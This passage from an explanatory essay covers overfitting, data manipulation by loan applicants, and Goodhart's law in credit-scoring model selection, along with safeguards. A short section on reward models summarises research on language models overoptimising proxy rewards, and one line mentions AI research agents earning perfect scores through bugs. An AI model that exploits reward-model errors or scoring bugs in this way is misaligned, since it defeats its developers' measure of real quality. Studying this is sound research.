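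The b² in the formula links the error to *ridge regression*, a common form of regularisation that adds a penalty proportional to the sum of a model's squared slopes. Hennessy and Goodhart show that the bias is proportional to this penalty when manipulation costs are quadratic.

### Manipulation-proof scoring

Hennessy and Goodhart also give a way to fit a model that stays accurate when applicants alter their details. For each candidate set of coefficients, the analyst works out how applicants would respond, alters the training data in the same way, and measures the prediction error on the altered data. In the example, this keeps the slope at 4 and lowers the intercept from 80 to 78. Applicants still add $500, but the predictions are now correct. If the cost of inflating the balance depends on the percentage by which an applicant inflates it, the correction reduces the slope instead.

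Manipulation does harm even when the lender's predictions are correct. Each applicant spends 1 unit on the alteration and gains no advantage, because everyone else does the same and the lender allows for it. Anyone who stopped would look like a worse risk than they are. A slope of 2 would cut this waste to a quarter of a unit but make predictions of repayment less accurate. A statistician who looks only at prediction error ignores the waste and, according to Hennessy and Goodhart, will choose the wrong amount of regularisation for society as a whole.

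To use this method, the lender must also know the cost of manipulation, c. If the lender believes c is 8 when it is really 4, applicants will add $1,000 and gain 4 points, but the lender will correct for only 2, leaving an error of 2 points. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) developed a manipulation-proof scoring method for quadratic costs, demonstrated it in simulations and implemented it in a field experiment in Kenya.

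### When do the coefficients stay stable?

In the bank-balance example every applicant gains equally from a higher score. Gamba and Hennessy, in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, use a more realistic incentive, in which the lender sets each interest rate so that it expects to earn the risk-free rate. If the risk-free rate is zero and the lender recovers half the loan after a default, then

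interest rate = 0.5/p − 0.5

where p is the predicted chance of repayment. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 saves the borrower about 17 percentage points of interest, while raising it from 0.9 to 1.0 saves fewer than 6. Risky borrowers therefore have more reason to inflate their details.

Gamba and Hennessy's numerical examples include a true intercept of 0.5, a true slope of 0.25 and a cost parameter of 1. With these values, a borrower whose true x is 0 will report about 0.36, and one whose true x is 1.8 will report about 1.93. The reported values are closer together than the true ones, so the same difference in repayment now goes with a smaller difference in reported x. A line through these two borrowers has a slope of 0.29 and an intercept of 0.40. If the lender refits its model on the new loans, both coefficients will change.

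Gamba and Hennessy prove that the coefficients stay the same after borrowers respond only if b is zero, meaning that the honest variable had no power to predict default. One direction is easy to see. If b is zero, the lender gives the variable no weight and nobody has a reason to alter it. For the other direction, note that a fitted line passes through the averages, so

new intercept + new slope × average reported x = average repayment = a + b × average true x

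If b is positive, borrowers inflate x, so the average reported value is higher than the average true value. The new intercept, the new slope, or both must then be smaller than before. Gamba and Hennessy show that the same holds for logistic models. In this setting, manipulation leaves a variable stable only if the lender has no use for it.

Unstable coefficients do not always mean poor predictions. Suppose borrowers can only choose whether to inflate a variable x by a fixed amount. If they all do it, the lender can lower the intercept and recover all the accuracy it had with honest data. Accuracy suffers when some borrowers inflate x and others don't, because the lender can no longer tell a safe borrower from a risky one who has altered the figures. Gamba and Hennessy find that a lender can even benefit from putting more weight on a variable, so that everybody manipulates it. In earlier work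 by Frankel and Kartik (2023), the lender's best response is to put less weight on it.

All these models assume that what borrowers do to raise their scores has no effect on repayment. But some borrowers raise them by paying off debts, which may well make them safer.

### Failures that need no search

None of these failures requires a search over many models. Hand's example uses only two models, and the Danish models all lost accuracy, including the plain regression. Rajan and colleagues fitted one standard model with a handful of variables. The lender in the manipulation examples starts with the exact coefficients for honest borrowers, so its predictions go wrong without any winner's curse or overtuning.

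However, a search can also make a lender more vulnerable. One way is through regularisation, as Friedman points out, and another is through the choice of variables. Suppose one candidate model uses bank balances and has an AUC of 0.760 on the validation set, while a second uses years of repayment history, which is harder to fake, and has an AUC of 0.752. The lender picks the first. But the validation loans went to people who applied before their balance affected the decision, so they had no reason to alter it. If some later applicants learn to alter their balances and others don't, the first model's AUC might fall to 0.740, and the lender would have been better off with the second.

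## In what sense are these failures Goodhart's law?

When a lender picks the bank-balance model for its higher AUC and then finds applicants padding their balances, this is Goodhart's law in roughly the form Goodhart had in mind. The law less clearly covers picking the best of 500 noisy scores, where nobody changes their behaviour in response. Whether it does depends on how broadly one defines the law, and on whether "ceases to be a good measure" means that the goal stops improving or that it gets worse.

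### Four variants

Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* proposes that at least four mechanisms can break a proxy when someone optimises it. Manheim and Garrabrant later defined them more formally and added subtypes. In their usage, a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation itself makes the relationship between proxy and goal collapse. This definition excludes population drift, which the lender's model doesn't cause.

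In the *regressional* variant, selecting for a high value of the proxy also selects for a large difference between the proxy and the goal. Garrabrant's example is picking basketball players by height. Height helps, but a random seven-footer in his twenties is probably not as good as the best player, who is only 6′3″. Similarly, when a lender picks the candidate model with the highest AUC out of many, that AUC is inflated. The match is close, and Garrabrant lists the winner's curse and the optimizer's curse as examples of this variant. He considers it by far the most benign, because the option with the highest proxy value is still the best one to pick.

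The *extremal* variant occurs when extreme values of the proxy come from conditions unlike those in which its relationship to the goal was observed. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8′11″ and needed leg braces to walk. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal failures to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Overtuning is the nearest case in lending. In the earlier example, if the two model families have equal numbers of candidates, a candidate that scores 0.752 has about a three-in-four chance of coming from the better family, A, while one that scores 0.772 almost certainly comes from the worse family, B. This fits the extremal variant only loosely, because the cause is still noise and nothing about the loans changes at high scores. Garrabrant nevertheless classes many cases of overfitting as extremal.

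The *causal* variant arises when someone acts on the proxy in a way that does not move the goal. For example, someone who wants to be taller might take up basketball because basketball players are tall. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses wind-speed data to site windmills, and builds so many that they alter the wind. The lender that stopped lending to drivers of white cars did something similar, since its decision removed the pattern from its records. This match is loose too, because those drivers were as risky as ever and only the lender's records had changed. Analysts who retrain a model on the validation loans are a clearer case, because they raise the score directly, like a teacher who alters the grades. Choosing between models can't be a causal failure, as Garrabrant points out, because the choice does not affect how well any of them performs.

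In the *adversarial* variant, someone with different aims responds to the proxy. For example, aspiring players lie about their height, and loan applicants borrow money from a relative before applying. The subprime lenders fit a subtype that Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect, after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. In this subtype, an incentive leads someone to change a factor that was constant or unrecorded when the measure was chosen. In the mortgage market, that factor was how carefully lenders screened borrowers.

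Garrabrant regards the adversarial variant as the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. An essay in response, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that this category is very broad and is defined in terms of agents, whereas the regressional and extremal variants are defined statistically. Manheim replied that failures involving several parties are single-party failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On that view, a padded bank balance is the same failure as the teacher's altered grades, except that the applicant does the altering.

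### Is overfitting an instance of the law?

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) states that overfitting can be regarded as an instance of the law. The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein agrees. In his account, the goal is accuracy on new data and the proxy is performance on the training data. Both improve at first, but then the goal stops improving, and with further training it often gets worse. He calls this decline the *strong version* of Goodhart's law, which holds that optimising a measure effectively enough makes the thing it measures worse, often much worse than if nobody had optimised anything. He adds that the optimizer's curse cannot explain the decline, because it accounts for a growing gap between proxy and goal but not for a fall in the goal itself.

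The strong version describes the average search in Cawley and Talbot's experiment fairly well, at least in the direction of the change. It is overstated as a general rule for validation scores, because most of the runs Schneider and colleagues analysed showed no overtuning.

A more basic objection is that Goodhart was describing something else. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a reprint of the 1975 paper, examines a new approach to monetary policy that the British authorities adopted in 1971. In *Goodhart's law*, he explains that his adage contains the core of the Lucas critique, which concerns people who adapt to the rules. The lender's 5,000 validation loans have already been repaid or defaulted, so using them for validation can't change their outcomes.

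Hennessy and Goodhart keep overfitting and Goodhart's law apart in their algebra. When applicants face quadratic manipulation costs and the lender ignores manipulation, the model's mean squared prediction error on future applicants is

E[e²] + 2(t/c) E[e] + (t/c)²

Here e is the error in the model's prediction for an honest applicant, t is the sum of the squared slopes and c is the cost of manipulation. Overfitting shows up in the first term. The quantity t/c, which Hennessy and Goodhart call *Goodhart bias*, was 2 percentage points in the bank-balance example. If the lender had unlimited honest data and the right form of model, e would shrink to zero and the overfitting would disappear, but the Goodhart bias would still be 2 points.

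One can reply that selection weakens a statistical relationship even when nobody reacts. In the earlier example with candidates of differing quality, the correlation between score and true AUC is 0.66 across all candidates and only 0.26 among the top 1% by score. But *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* notes that restricting the range usually lowers a correlation, and expresses doubt that the law is about this effect. A seven-foot basketball player is still better on average than a 6′3″ one, so height is no worse a measure at the top. Likewise, each extra 0.001 of validation score predicts 0.00043 more true AUC among the lender's best candidates, the same as among the mediocre ones. The essay suggests reserving the name "Goodhart's law" for failures beyond the error that any imperfect measure produces.

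That seems right when the lender chooses from a fixed list. The relationship between score and quality still holds, and the lender's only mistake is to take the winning score at face value. It is less convincing once analysts use old scores to build new candidates. In the coin-tossing example, each model's score was a fair guide to its accuracy, but the majority vote's score was not. The data stayed the same but the analyst's behaviour changed, and Goodhart's own account allows for a target changing the behaviour of those who set it.

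One benchmark for answering questions about images rearranged an existing dataset so that the common answers to a given type of question differed between training and test. If most training answers were "yes", for instance, most test answers might be "no". This was meant to penalise models that guessed from the wording without looking at the picture. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney and colleagues, 2020) found that most published methods relied on knowing how the split had been built. The benchmark had no official validation set, so most teams also used the test set to choose their models. A program that drew its answers at random beat the best published results on some types of question. Teney and colleagues call this a striking example of Goodhart's law. The term fits because the researchers adapted their methods to the benchmark, even though the images and questions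 did not change in response.

### When does pushing the proxy stop helping?

*Constructing Goodhart* looks for a simple model in which optimising a proxy is worse than doing nothing, and finds such models surprisingly hard to build. If the proxy is the goal plus unrelated noise, raising the proxy keeps helping under a wide range of assumptions. The essay solves this by adding trade-offs. Its example is the old story of a Soviet nail factory judged by the number of nails it makes. While the factory has obvious faults, fixing them can raise both the number and the quality of its nails. Once it has made every improvement that doesn't involve a trade-off, it can make more nails only by making them smaller.

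Readers discussing the essay reduced this to two variables. Suppose the goal is x + y, but only x is measurable, and the possible choices satisfy x² + y² ≤ 2. Away from the boundary, raising x while holding y fixed always increases the total. The best choice is x = y = 1, for a total of 2. Raising x to its maximum of about 1.41 forces y down to zero and reduces the total to 1.41, even with no noise. The lender could face the same trade-off late in its tuning. A poor model can usually be improved for everyone at once, but two good ones may differ as models A and B did, with A ahead on AUC and B on profit.

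Noise can also undo the benefit of optimisation if it has the wrong shape. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study a large set of candidates, each with a true value G and a measured value

M = G + ξ

where ξ is the discrepancy between the two. In all but one of their theorems, they assume that ξ is independent of G. The correlation between M and G across all candidates is then 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² is the variance of ξ divided by the variance of G. To represent optimisation, they keep only the candidates with the highest M and ask what happens to G as this group gets smaller.

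| Distribution of the goal | Distribution of the discrepancy | What happens as selection tightens |
|---|---|---|
| Even between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The average goal rises, then levels off |
| Normal | Normal | The average goal keeps rising, though its correlation with the proxy slowly fades |
| Even between 0 and 1 | Power law | The average goal rises, then falls back to the average of all candidates |
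| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The proxy remains an excellent guide |
| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | Proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top candidates |

Suppose ξ follows a power law, so that the chance of it exceeding some large x is proportional to 1/x³. A discrepancy that exceeds x then does so by x/2 on average. Suppose also that only candidates with M above 3 are kept. A candidate with a true value of 1 needs a discrepancy of at least 2 to pass, and those that pass overshoot by 1 on average, so their average M is 4. A candidate with a true value of 0 needs at least 3 and overshoots by 1.5 on average, for an average M of 4.5. Among the candidates that pass, the worse ones therefore have higher scores on average. With exponential errors, the average overshoot is the same however large the required discrepancy is, which is why the goal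 levels off in the first row. With normal errors, the average overshoot shrinks as the required discrepancy grows, so better candidates still score higher on average.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a strict rule of thumb from the power-law case with a bounded goal, where harm starts once the selected share falls to about ε. If proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.9, it may be counterproductive to be more selective than the top 49%. A lender that picks one model out of 100 is selecting the top 1%, which would require a correlation of 0.99995 to be safe, and few lenders have a metric that good. But the rule depends heavily on the assumed distributions. When the goal also follows a power law, the harm can start much later, in one of their examples only at a selected share of about one in four million.

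Independent errors also can't make the result of a search worse on average than a random pick. A better candidate needs less luck to pass any threshold, so the candidates that pass are at least as good on average as the whole pool. Independent errors can still make a search useless, or undo the gains from a shorter one, but they aren't enough to produce Sohl-Dickstein's strong version of Goodhart's law.

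Worse candidates may have more erratic scores. In the one theorem where El-Mhamdi and Hoang let the discrepancy depend on the goal, it averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is thicker where the goal is worse. Selecting ever higher scores then makes the average value of the goal worse without limit. The two model families are a mild example of this. Picking a model at random from the two families gives an average true AUC of 0.7475, while searching over 50 versions of each gave 0.7450.

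### What changes without independence

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption in two settings. In the first, G and ξ are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. As the threshold m rises, the average goal among the selected candidates approaches

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = 4 and b = 1, the average goal is 0.8m if the two are unrelated, about 0.71m if c is 1, and m if c is −1. Dependence changes how fast the goal improves but not the direction. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome *benign*, because the goal keeps rising even though its correlation with the proxy falls to zero among the selected candidates.

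They assume that the goal varies more than the discrepancy. If it varies less, a + c can be negative, and a higher proxy then tends to mean a worse goal. The lender is in this position late in its tuning, when true AUC has a spread of 0.005 and the error has a spread of 0.0057. Even so, choosing models with higher validation scores would tend to pick worse ones only if the correlation between quality and error were below about −0.88. Better models would almost always have to get less favourable errors, and it's hard to see why that would happen.

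In the second setting the goal cannot go below zero, and the discrepancy is heavy-tailed and tends to be larger when the goal is small. A very high score is then almost certainly due to a large discrepancy, so the goal is usually small. As the threshold m rises, the average goal falls towards zero in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b now means a thinner tail. Doubling the threshold divides the average goal by four at b = 3 and by sixteen at b = 5. In this example, a *thinner* tail therefore makes the average goal fall faster, the opposite of what one would expect from the results for independent errors.

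Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve the word "strong" for cases like this, where the goal goes to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used it for a weaker condition, a negative correlation among the top candidates. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that such a collapse is possible, but their proof uses one specially constructed relationship between goal and error, so it doesn't establish how often real proxies behave that way.

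### A data leak in one candidate out of a thousand

An AUC can't exceed 1, so its errors can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), a paper on language-model training, treats a bounded quantity as heavy-tailed in practice if it can reach large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well within its range. For the lender, the most likely source of large errors is a bug.

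Suppose one candidate in 1,000 has a *data leak*, meaning that it uses information the lender would not have when someone applies. One of its variables might be the number of reminder letters sent to the borrower, which the lender's database stores alongside the application. The leak adds 0.15 to the model's validation AUC. The chance that a search of n candidates includes at least one leak is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

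A leaky candidate scores about 0.90, far above what any candidate without leakage could reach, so it is selected whenever it is in the pool. The table uses the same spread of quality and noise as before, with an average true AUC of 0.750 for candidates without leakage. Of the last two columns, one assumes that leaky models perform as well in use as any other candidate, and the other assumes that they average only 0.700 because they relied on a variable that is blank for every new applicant.

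| Candidates | Chance of a leak | Average winning score | True AUC of winner, leaky models no worse | True AUC of winner, leaky models at 0.700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.763 | 0.7550 | 0.7545 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.782 | 0.7575 | 0.7527 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.855 | 0.7545 | 0.7229 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.907 | 0.7536 | 0.7040 |

If leaky models are no worse than the others, a long search loses part of its gain but still does no worse than picking a model at random. If they are worse, the search works best with only about 25 candidates, and a search of 5,000 does far worse than the average model without leakage, even though the winning score keeps rising as the search gets longer.

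The leak rate is invented, but comparable errors do occur, such as the bugs behind some of the AI research agents' perfect scores.

### Reward models

The best-known measurements of a proxy and a goal diverging are from language-model training. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two responses a person would prefer, then adjust the language model to produce responses that the reward model rates highly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model to measure the goal cheaply, and trained smaller proxy models on its judgments. When they generated n responses and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed d(α − βd), where d measures how far the selection has moved from the language model's usual responses, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gold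 score therefore rises until d = α/2β and then falls. Gao and colleagues point out that normally distributed independent noise would never produce such a fall, so something else must contribute. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but Kwa and colleagues later proved that this can fail if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. The language model can then get an arbitrarily high reward while staying very close to the original model and getting no better. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, weakening the penalty lets the goal rise without limit. The two public reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent of quality, so light tails alone don't guarantee safety.

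### What the general account adds

The simplest statistical account of selection predicts that a longer search finds a better model but overstates its quality by more. The general account of Goodhart's law predicts that performance on the true goal can eventually fall as the search continues. This can happen when the metric has rare large errors, when its errors are larger for worse candidates, when improving the metric sacrifices something it omits, or when people change their behaviour in response. The gold scores fell even though nobody was gaming the metric, so the simplest account is insufficient even without gaming.

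The two accounts also have different implications for how a lender should treat a surprisingly good score and whether more data would help. With normal noise, a higher score always means a better model on average, and the shrinkage formula would correct a score of 0.90 to about 0.815. A lender that knows leaks are possible should instead expect 0.750 or less, and should prefer a candidate that scored 0.77. A thousand times as many validation loans would remove nearly all the sampling noise, but those records would also include the reminder letters, so the leaky model would still score highest.

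The general account is much weaker on timing and size. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that it is not yet clear how to use their analysis to predict overfitting, partly because nobody knows which distribution best describes the models a long search produces. Anyone who can't measure the goal also can't see the discrepancy. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest studying the tails of real proxies instead, and a lender could do this with its own validation scores. A leak that added 0.15 to an average candidate's score would stand out, because it would put that candidate nearly 20 standard deviations above the average. A leak that added 0.02 would not stand out, because it would give an average candidate a score of 0.770, about the same as the best of 100 candidates without a leak. The leaking candidate would win roughly half of the 100-candidate searches in which it appeared.

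## Which safeguards work, and against which failure?

Most safeguards work against one kind of failure, and some make another kind worse. A fresh test set would miss the data leak, and so would a larger validation set. A reviewer who asked when each variable becomes available would find the leak quickly, but wouldn't correct a score that is too high by luck.

### Testing the winner on untouched loans

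The simplest remedy for an inflated score is to score the winning model once more, on loans that were not used in the search. If the lender has only its 5,000 loans, it can choose the model on 2,500 and test it on the other 2,500. Each half has 125 defaulters, so the standard error of an AUC rises from about 0.018 to 0.026.

Holding out half of the 5,000 loans for testing does little harm to the choice of model. In the earlier example with 100 candidates of differing quality, the winner's average true AUC drops from 0.758 to 0.757. The loss of precision matters more. When all 5,000 loans are used for validation, the winning score is 0.011 too high on average, and its root-mean-square error, which also includes ordinary sampling error, is about 0.021. The test score on 2,500 loans is unbiased, but its root-mean-square error is 0.026. If the candidates are less alike, the test score becomes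 the more accurate of the two. With a correlation of 0.6 between the candidates' errors, the winning score on 5,000 loans would have a root-mean-square error of 0.031.

Testing on loans that reach the end of their term during the search takes less data away from training and validation, since the analysts could not have used those loans earlier.

A test set also works only once. If the result is disappointing and the analysts go back to tuning, the test loans become validation loans. For teams that can't avoid retesting, Thresholdout and the Ladder limit the feedback from each test, but their formal guarantees are weak with so few defaulters.

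### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation uses the same loans for choosing and for testing, but never in the same round. It has two loops:

1. The outer loop divides the loans into, say, five parts and sets one aside.
2. The inner loop runs the entire search on the other four parts, comparing candidates by ordinary cross-validation, and picks a winner.
3. The lender refits the winner on all four parts and scores it on the part it set aside.
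4. It repeats this until each part has served once as the test, then averages the five outer scores.

The loans used to calculate each outer score had no influence on the model being tested. All 250 defaulters contribute to the average of these scores, so its standard error should be nearer 0.018 than 0.026. The lender can't be sure of the exact figure because, as Schneider and colleagues note, no unbiased estimate exists for the variance of a cross-validation score.

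The main drawback of nested cross-validation is the computing it requires. With 100 candidates and five parts in each loop, the lender fits about 2,500 models, compared with 500 for ordinary cross-validation. The result also describes the search procedure rather than one particular model, since the five rounds may pick five different winners. The lender then has to run the search once more on all its loans to get the model it will use.

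*An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (Szepannek, 2020) describes a more practical obstacle for traditional lenders. Scorecard builders sort each variable into bands, such as ranges of income, then inspect and adjust the bands by hand. They can't repeat that work for every split, so they usually rely on a single holdout set. A nested procedure would require an analyst to redo every adjustment five times, each time without using what they remembered about the other loans.

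Software that automates the banding can hide part of the search. One package that Szepannek reviews, glmdisc, can choose the bands that give the highest Gini on validation data. An analyst who runs it this way has already used the validation loans to choose bands before comparing any finished scorecards.

### Counting the trials

A lender can also discount the winning score instead of splitting its data. Anyone who has all the candidates' scores can use the shrinkage formula given earlier. Someone who sees only the winner, such as a manager or a client, at least needs to know how many candidates there were.

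Investment researchers have a worked-out version of this discount. They test trading strategies on past prices and rank them by the *Sharpe ratio*, which is a strategy's average return above the safe rate divided by the standard deviation of its returns. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, first estimate how high the best of N worthless strategies would score:

benchmark = S × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

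S is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The bracketed term approximates the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. For N = 100 it is 2.53, close to the exact value of 2.51. The second step is an ordinary significance test that compares the winner with this benchmark instead of with zero.

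Suppose the best strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of daily returns, and the ratios across trials have a standard deviation of 0.45. If returns are normally distributed, the standard error of a single ratio is also about 0.45.

| Strategies tried | Benchmark | Confidence that the winner beats it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99.96% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 96% |
| 100 | 1.14 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 53% |

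The same record is almost conclusive for a strategy that someone tested alone, and worth very little as the best of 1,000. (The full formula also allows for lopsided returns and for frequent extreme ones, which make a Sharpe ratio less reliable.)

The lender can apply the same method to its winner, which scored 0.769, compared with 0.750 for the average candidate. Each candidate's own error has a standard deviation of 0.0057, so the best of 100 equally good candidates would lead the average by about 0.014 through luck. The winner leads by 0.019, and the lender can again be about 79% confident that this is more than luck would produce.

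This method can discount too much. If the lender used the spread of the candidates' scores, 0.0076, as its measure of luck, the benchmark would rise to 0.019 and the confidence would fall to 50%. But part of that spread comes from real differences between the candidates. The method suits trading strategies, most of which may well be worthless, better than it suits default models, nearly all of which work to some degree.

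The number of trials is also hard to count correctly. An automated search over 500 settings is 500 trials, though an analyst may remember it as one. But 100 near-copies of one regression offer fewer independent chances of a lucky score than 100 different models. If analysts build each model in response to earlier scores, even an exact count can lead them to underestimate the inflation, as the majority vote of coin-tossing models showed. Logging every validation score automatically takes almost no effort and preserves the information needed for both shrinkage and deflation.

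### Steadier scores for a better choice

An untouched test set can show that the lender chose a poor model, but only after the choice. The lender needs less noise in the validation scores it uses to compare models if it is to choose a better one.

Schneider and colleagues used the 14,400 random searches that Nagler and colleagues ran to estimate how much this helps. The table shows their estimates for a penalised regression tuned for accuracy. Test regret is the gap in true performance between the chosen configuration and the best one tried.

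| Data and scoring method | Model fits per candidate | Inflation of the winning score | Test regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 cases, one 80/20 split | 1 | 0.030 | 0.011 |
| 500 cases, five random 80/20 splits | 5 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| 500 cases, five-fold cross-validation | 5 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 500 cases, five-fold cross-validation repeated five times | 25 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| 5,000 cases, one 80/20 split | 1 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

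The first fivefold increase in computing halves the regret, but the next reduces it by only another 0.0015. More data helps the most, though few lenders can add more defaults to their data when they need them. With AUC as the metric, the starting values are about twice as high, at 0.052 and 0.022. These figures are rough because they assume that each safeguard has the same effect for every metric and algorithm.

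*Reshuffling* means drawing a new split for every candidate, which requires no extra model fits. Over all the searches, it made overtuning slightly more common, but for AUC with a single split, which is how the lender works, it reduced the odds of overtuning by 23% and the regret by 0.006. It also raised the inflation of the winning score by 0.055. A lender that reshuffles would therefore choose a better model but, without a test set, have a much less accurate estimate of its performance.

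This result seems to conflict with the earlier calculation in which scoring candidates on different loans led to a worse choice. That calculation treated the candidates' own errors as unrelated. In a real search, models with similar settings tend to share their luck, so one split can favour a whole group of them from start to finish, and changing the split spreads the luck around. (The fixed, hidden splits that helped AI research agents came with other changes, including outside scoring.)

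Another safeguard, which needs more data, is to keep a third set of loans for choosing among the final candidate models. Schneider and colleagues cite a study by Lévesque, who tuned support vector machines on 118 datasets. He found that a separate selection set made the final models worse, because it took data away from the search, while reshuffling the training and validation splits improved them.

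### Stopping early and keeping it simple

A lender could guard against overtuning by stopping the search sooner. Makarova and colleagues proposed a stopping rule for searches that learn from earlier scores. The rule ends the search when the improvement that still seems possible is too small to matter given the noise in the cross-validation score. In Schneider and colleagues' reanalysis, this rule reduced the size of overtuning episodes by about a quarter.

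They consider that benefit modest. The searches already used five-fold cross-validation, so there was less for early stopping to prevent, and a search that stops too soon may miss a better model. Stopping early saves computation either way, but it protects the choice of model only when later candidates are more likely to be misleading than earlier ones, as in the example with data leaks, where the best search had only about 25 candidates.

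Under the *one-standard-error rule*, the lender accepts slightly lower measured performance in return for a simpler model. The lender finds the best score, subtracts one standard error, and takes the simplest model that scores above the result. *Classification and Regression Trees* (1984), by Leo Breiman and colleagues, popularised the rule as a way to decide how far to prune a decision tree.

The result depends on which standard error the lender subtracts from the best AUC among its 100 candidates, 0.769. If the lender subtracts 0.018, the standard error of a single AUC, the cut-off is 0.751 and about 45% of the candidates qualify. But all the candidates share most of that error. Subtracting the standard error of the difference between two candidates' AUCs, 0.008, gives a cut-off of 0.761.

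If a plain regression scored 0.755, the lender would choose it over the winner under the looser version of the rule. Assuming simple models are otherwise no better or worse than the rest, the shrinkage formula puts the regression's true AUC at 0.752 and the winner's at 0.758, so the lender gives up 0.006. That loss may be acceptable if the regression's performance holds up better over time, as Hand argued. But simplicity doesn't always help when conditions change. On one of Nagarsekar and colleagues' protein tasks, the networks that worked best on new proteins were four times as wide as those validation selected, and less regularised.

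"Simplest" can also be hard to define. Most people would agree that a regression with 10 variables is simpler than one with 30, but it is much less clear whether 200 deep trees are simpler than 800 shallow ones.

### Choosing by profit or by honest probabilities

None of these methods helps if the metric is wrong. A lender that knows its costs can choose a model by expected profit, but profit measured on past loans is noisy too. Suppose two models each approve 4,000 of the 5,000 validation borrowers and earn about $260,000. They differ on 500 borrowers, whom only one of them would approve, so only those 500 loans affect the comparison. If about 14% of them defaulted, and a default costs $600 while a repaid loan earns $100, the difference in profit has a standard error of about $5,400. One model would have to earn roughly 4% more than the other before the lender could be reasonably confident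 that it was better.

A lender that needs accurate default rates can use a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the best expected score to an honest probability. The Brier score is one example. For a borrower with a 5% risk of default, a prediction of p has an expected score of

0.05 × (1 − p)² + 0.95 × p²

For loans with a 5% default rate, the expected Brier score is lowest, at 0.0475, when the model predicts 5%. Predicting 2.5% raises it to 0.0481, so the Brier score penalises halved predictions, which do not change AUC.

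Tuning may also affect calibration more than ranking. In Dening and colleagues' 49 survival datasets, unexplained differences between datasets accounted for 67% of the variation in ranking performance. The method, the selection metric and measured features of the data, such as its size, accounted for 23% of that variation, but 71% of the variation in calibration error. A long search for a higher AUC may therefore achieve less than the same effort spent on calibration.

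No scoring rule is right for every purpose, however. Dening and colleagues also tuned models to predict *when* an event would happen, which more than doubled the calibration error of boosted trees compared with tuning for the Brier score. The Brier score, like AUC, also ignores the size of the loan.

### Adding a second metric

Lenders often respond to the limits of AUC by adding another metric, such as a calibration test or the gap in approval rates between men and women. Once they use that metric to choose between models, they are optimising it too. Suppose 100 candidates all have a true approval gap of 3 percentage points, and each gap is measured with an independent standard error of 1 point. The smallest measured gap will average 0.5 points. A lender that picks that candidate will believe it has nearly removed the gap, but the true gap will still be 3 points. D-hacking exploits this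 effect. Adding a term to a metric can also reward entrants for making their predictions worse, as Home Credit's stability formula did.

When Nagarsekar and colleagues ranked networks by validation error together with their measure of overfitting, their choice of network got worse on one protein task but improved in the other three main comparisons. After they removed networks that had stopped responding to their inputs, the choice on that protein task was still worse, and only one of the three improvements was still statistically significant.

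A second metric is more useful as a check kept out of the search. The lender can choose a model by one metric, such as AUC, and check another, such as KS, once at the end against a threshold set beforehand. It should run that check on different loans, because the luck that raised the chosen model's AUC on the validation set probably raised its KS there too.

### Lending to applicants the model would decline

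The only direct way to learn how declined applicants would have repaid is to lend to some of them. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants and would normally decline 2,000 because they fall in a band with a predicted default rate of 25%. The lender approves 200 of those 2,000 at random. At the costs used before, each of these loans loses $75 on average, so the experiment costs $15,000, or about 3% of the $450,000 that the lender earns from the 8,000 people it approves normally.

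The lender can then estimate the band's default rate with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is precise enough to show whether the rate is above the break-even point of 14.3%. The lender can also add these borrowers to its validation set, counting each one ten times to represent the people it still declined.

The sample is too small to answer questions about small subgroups. If one declined applicant in 20 has had a recent bankruptcy, the sample will include only about ten of them. The weights also make the AUC noisier, since one unusual defaulter now counts as ten. The applicants must be chosen at random, because staff who pick the most promising ones would recreate the original problem. About 50 of the 200 borrowers will default on loans that the lender expected to go badly, so the lender needs to keep the loans small and exclude anyone for whom a default would do serious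 harm.

### Out-of-time tests, monitoring and refitting

An out-of-time sample can reveal drift that a random split can't, but it requires keeping the newest loans out of the training set. It reveals only changes that have already happened, not how people will respond to a new model. If analysts use these loans to choose between candidate models, they need an even later sample for the final test.

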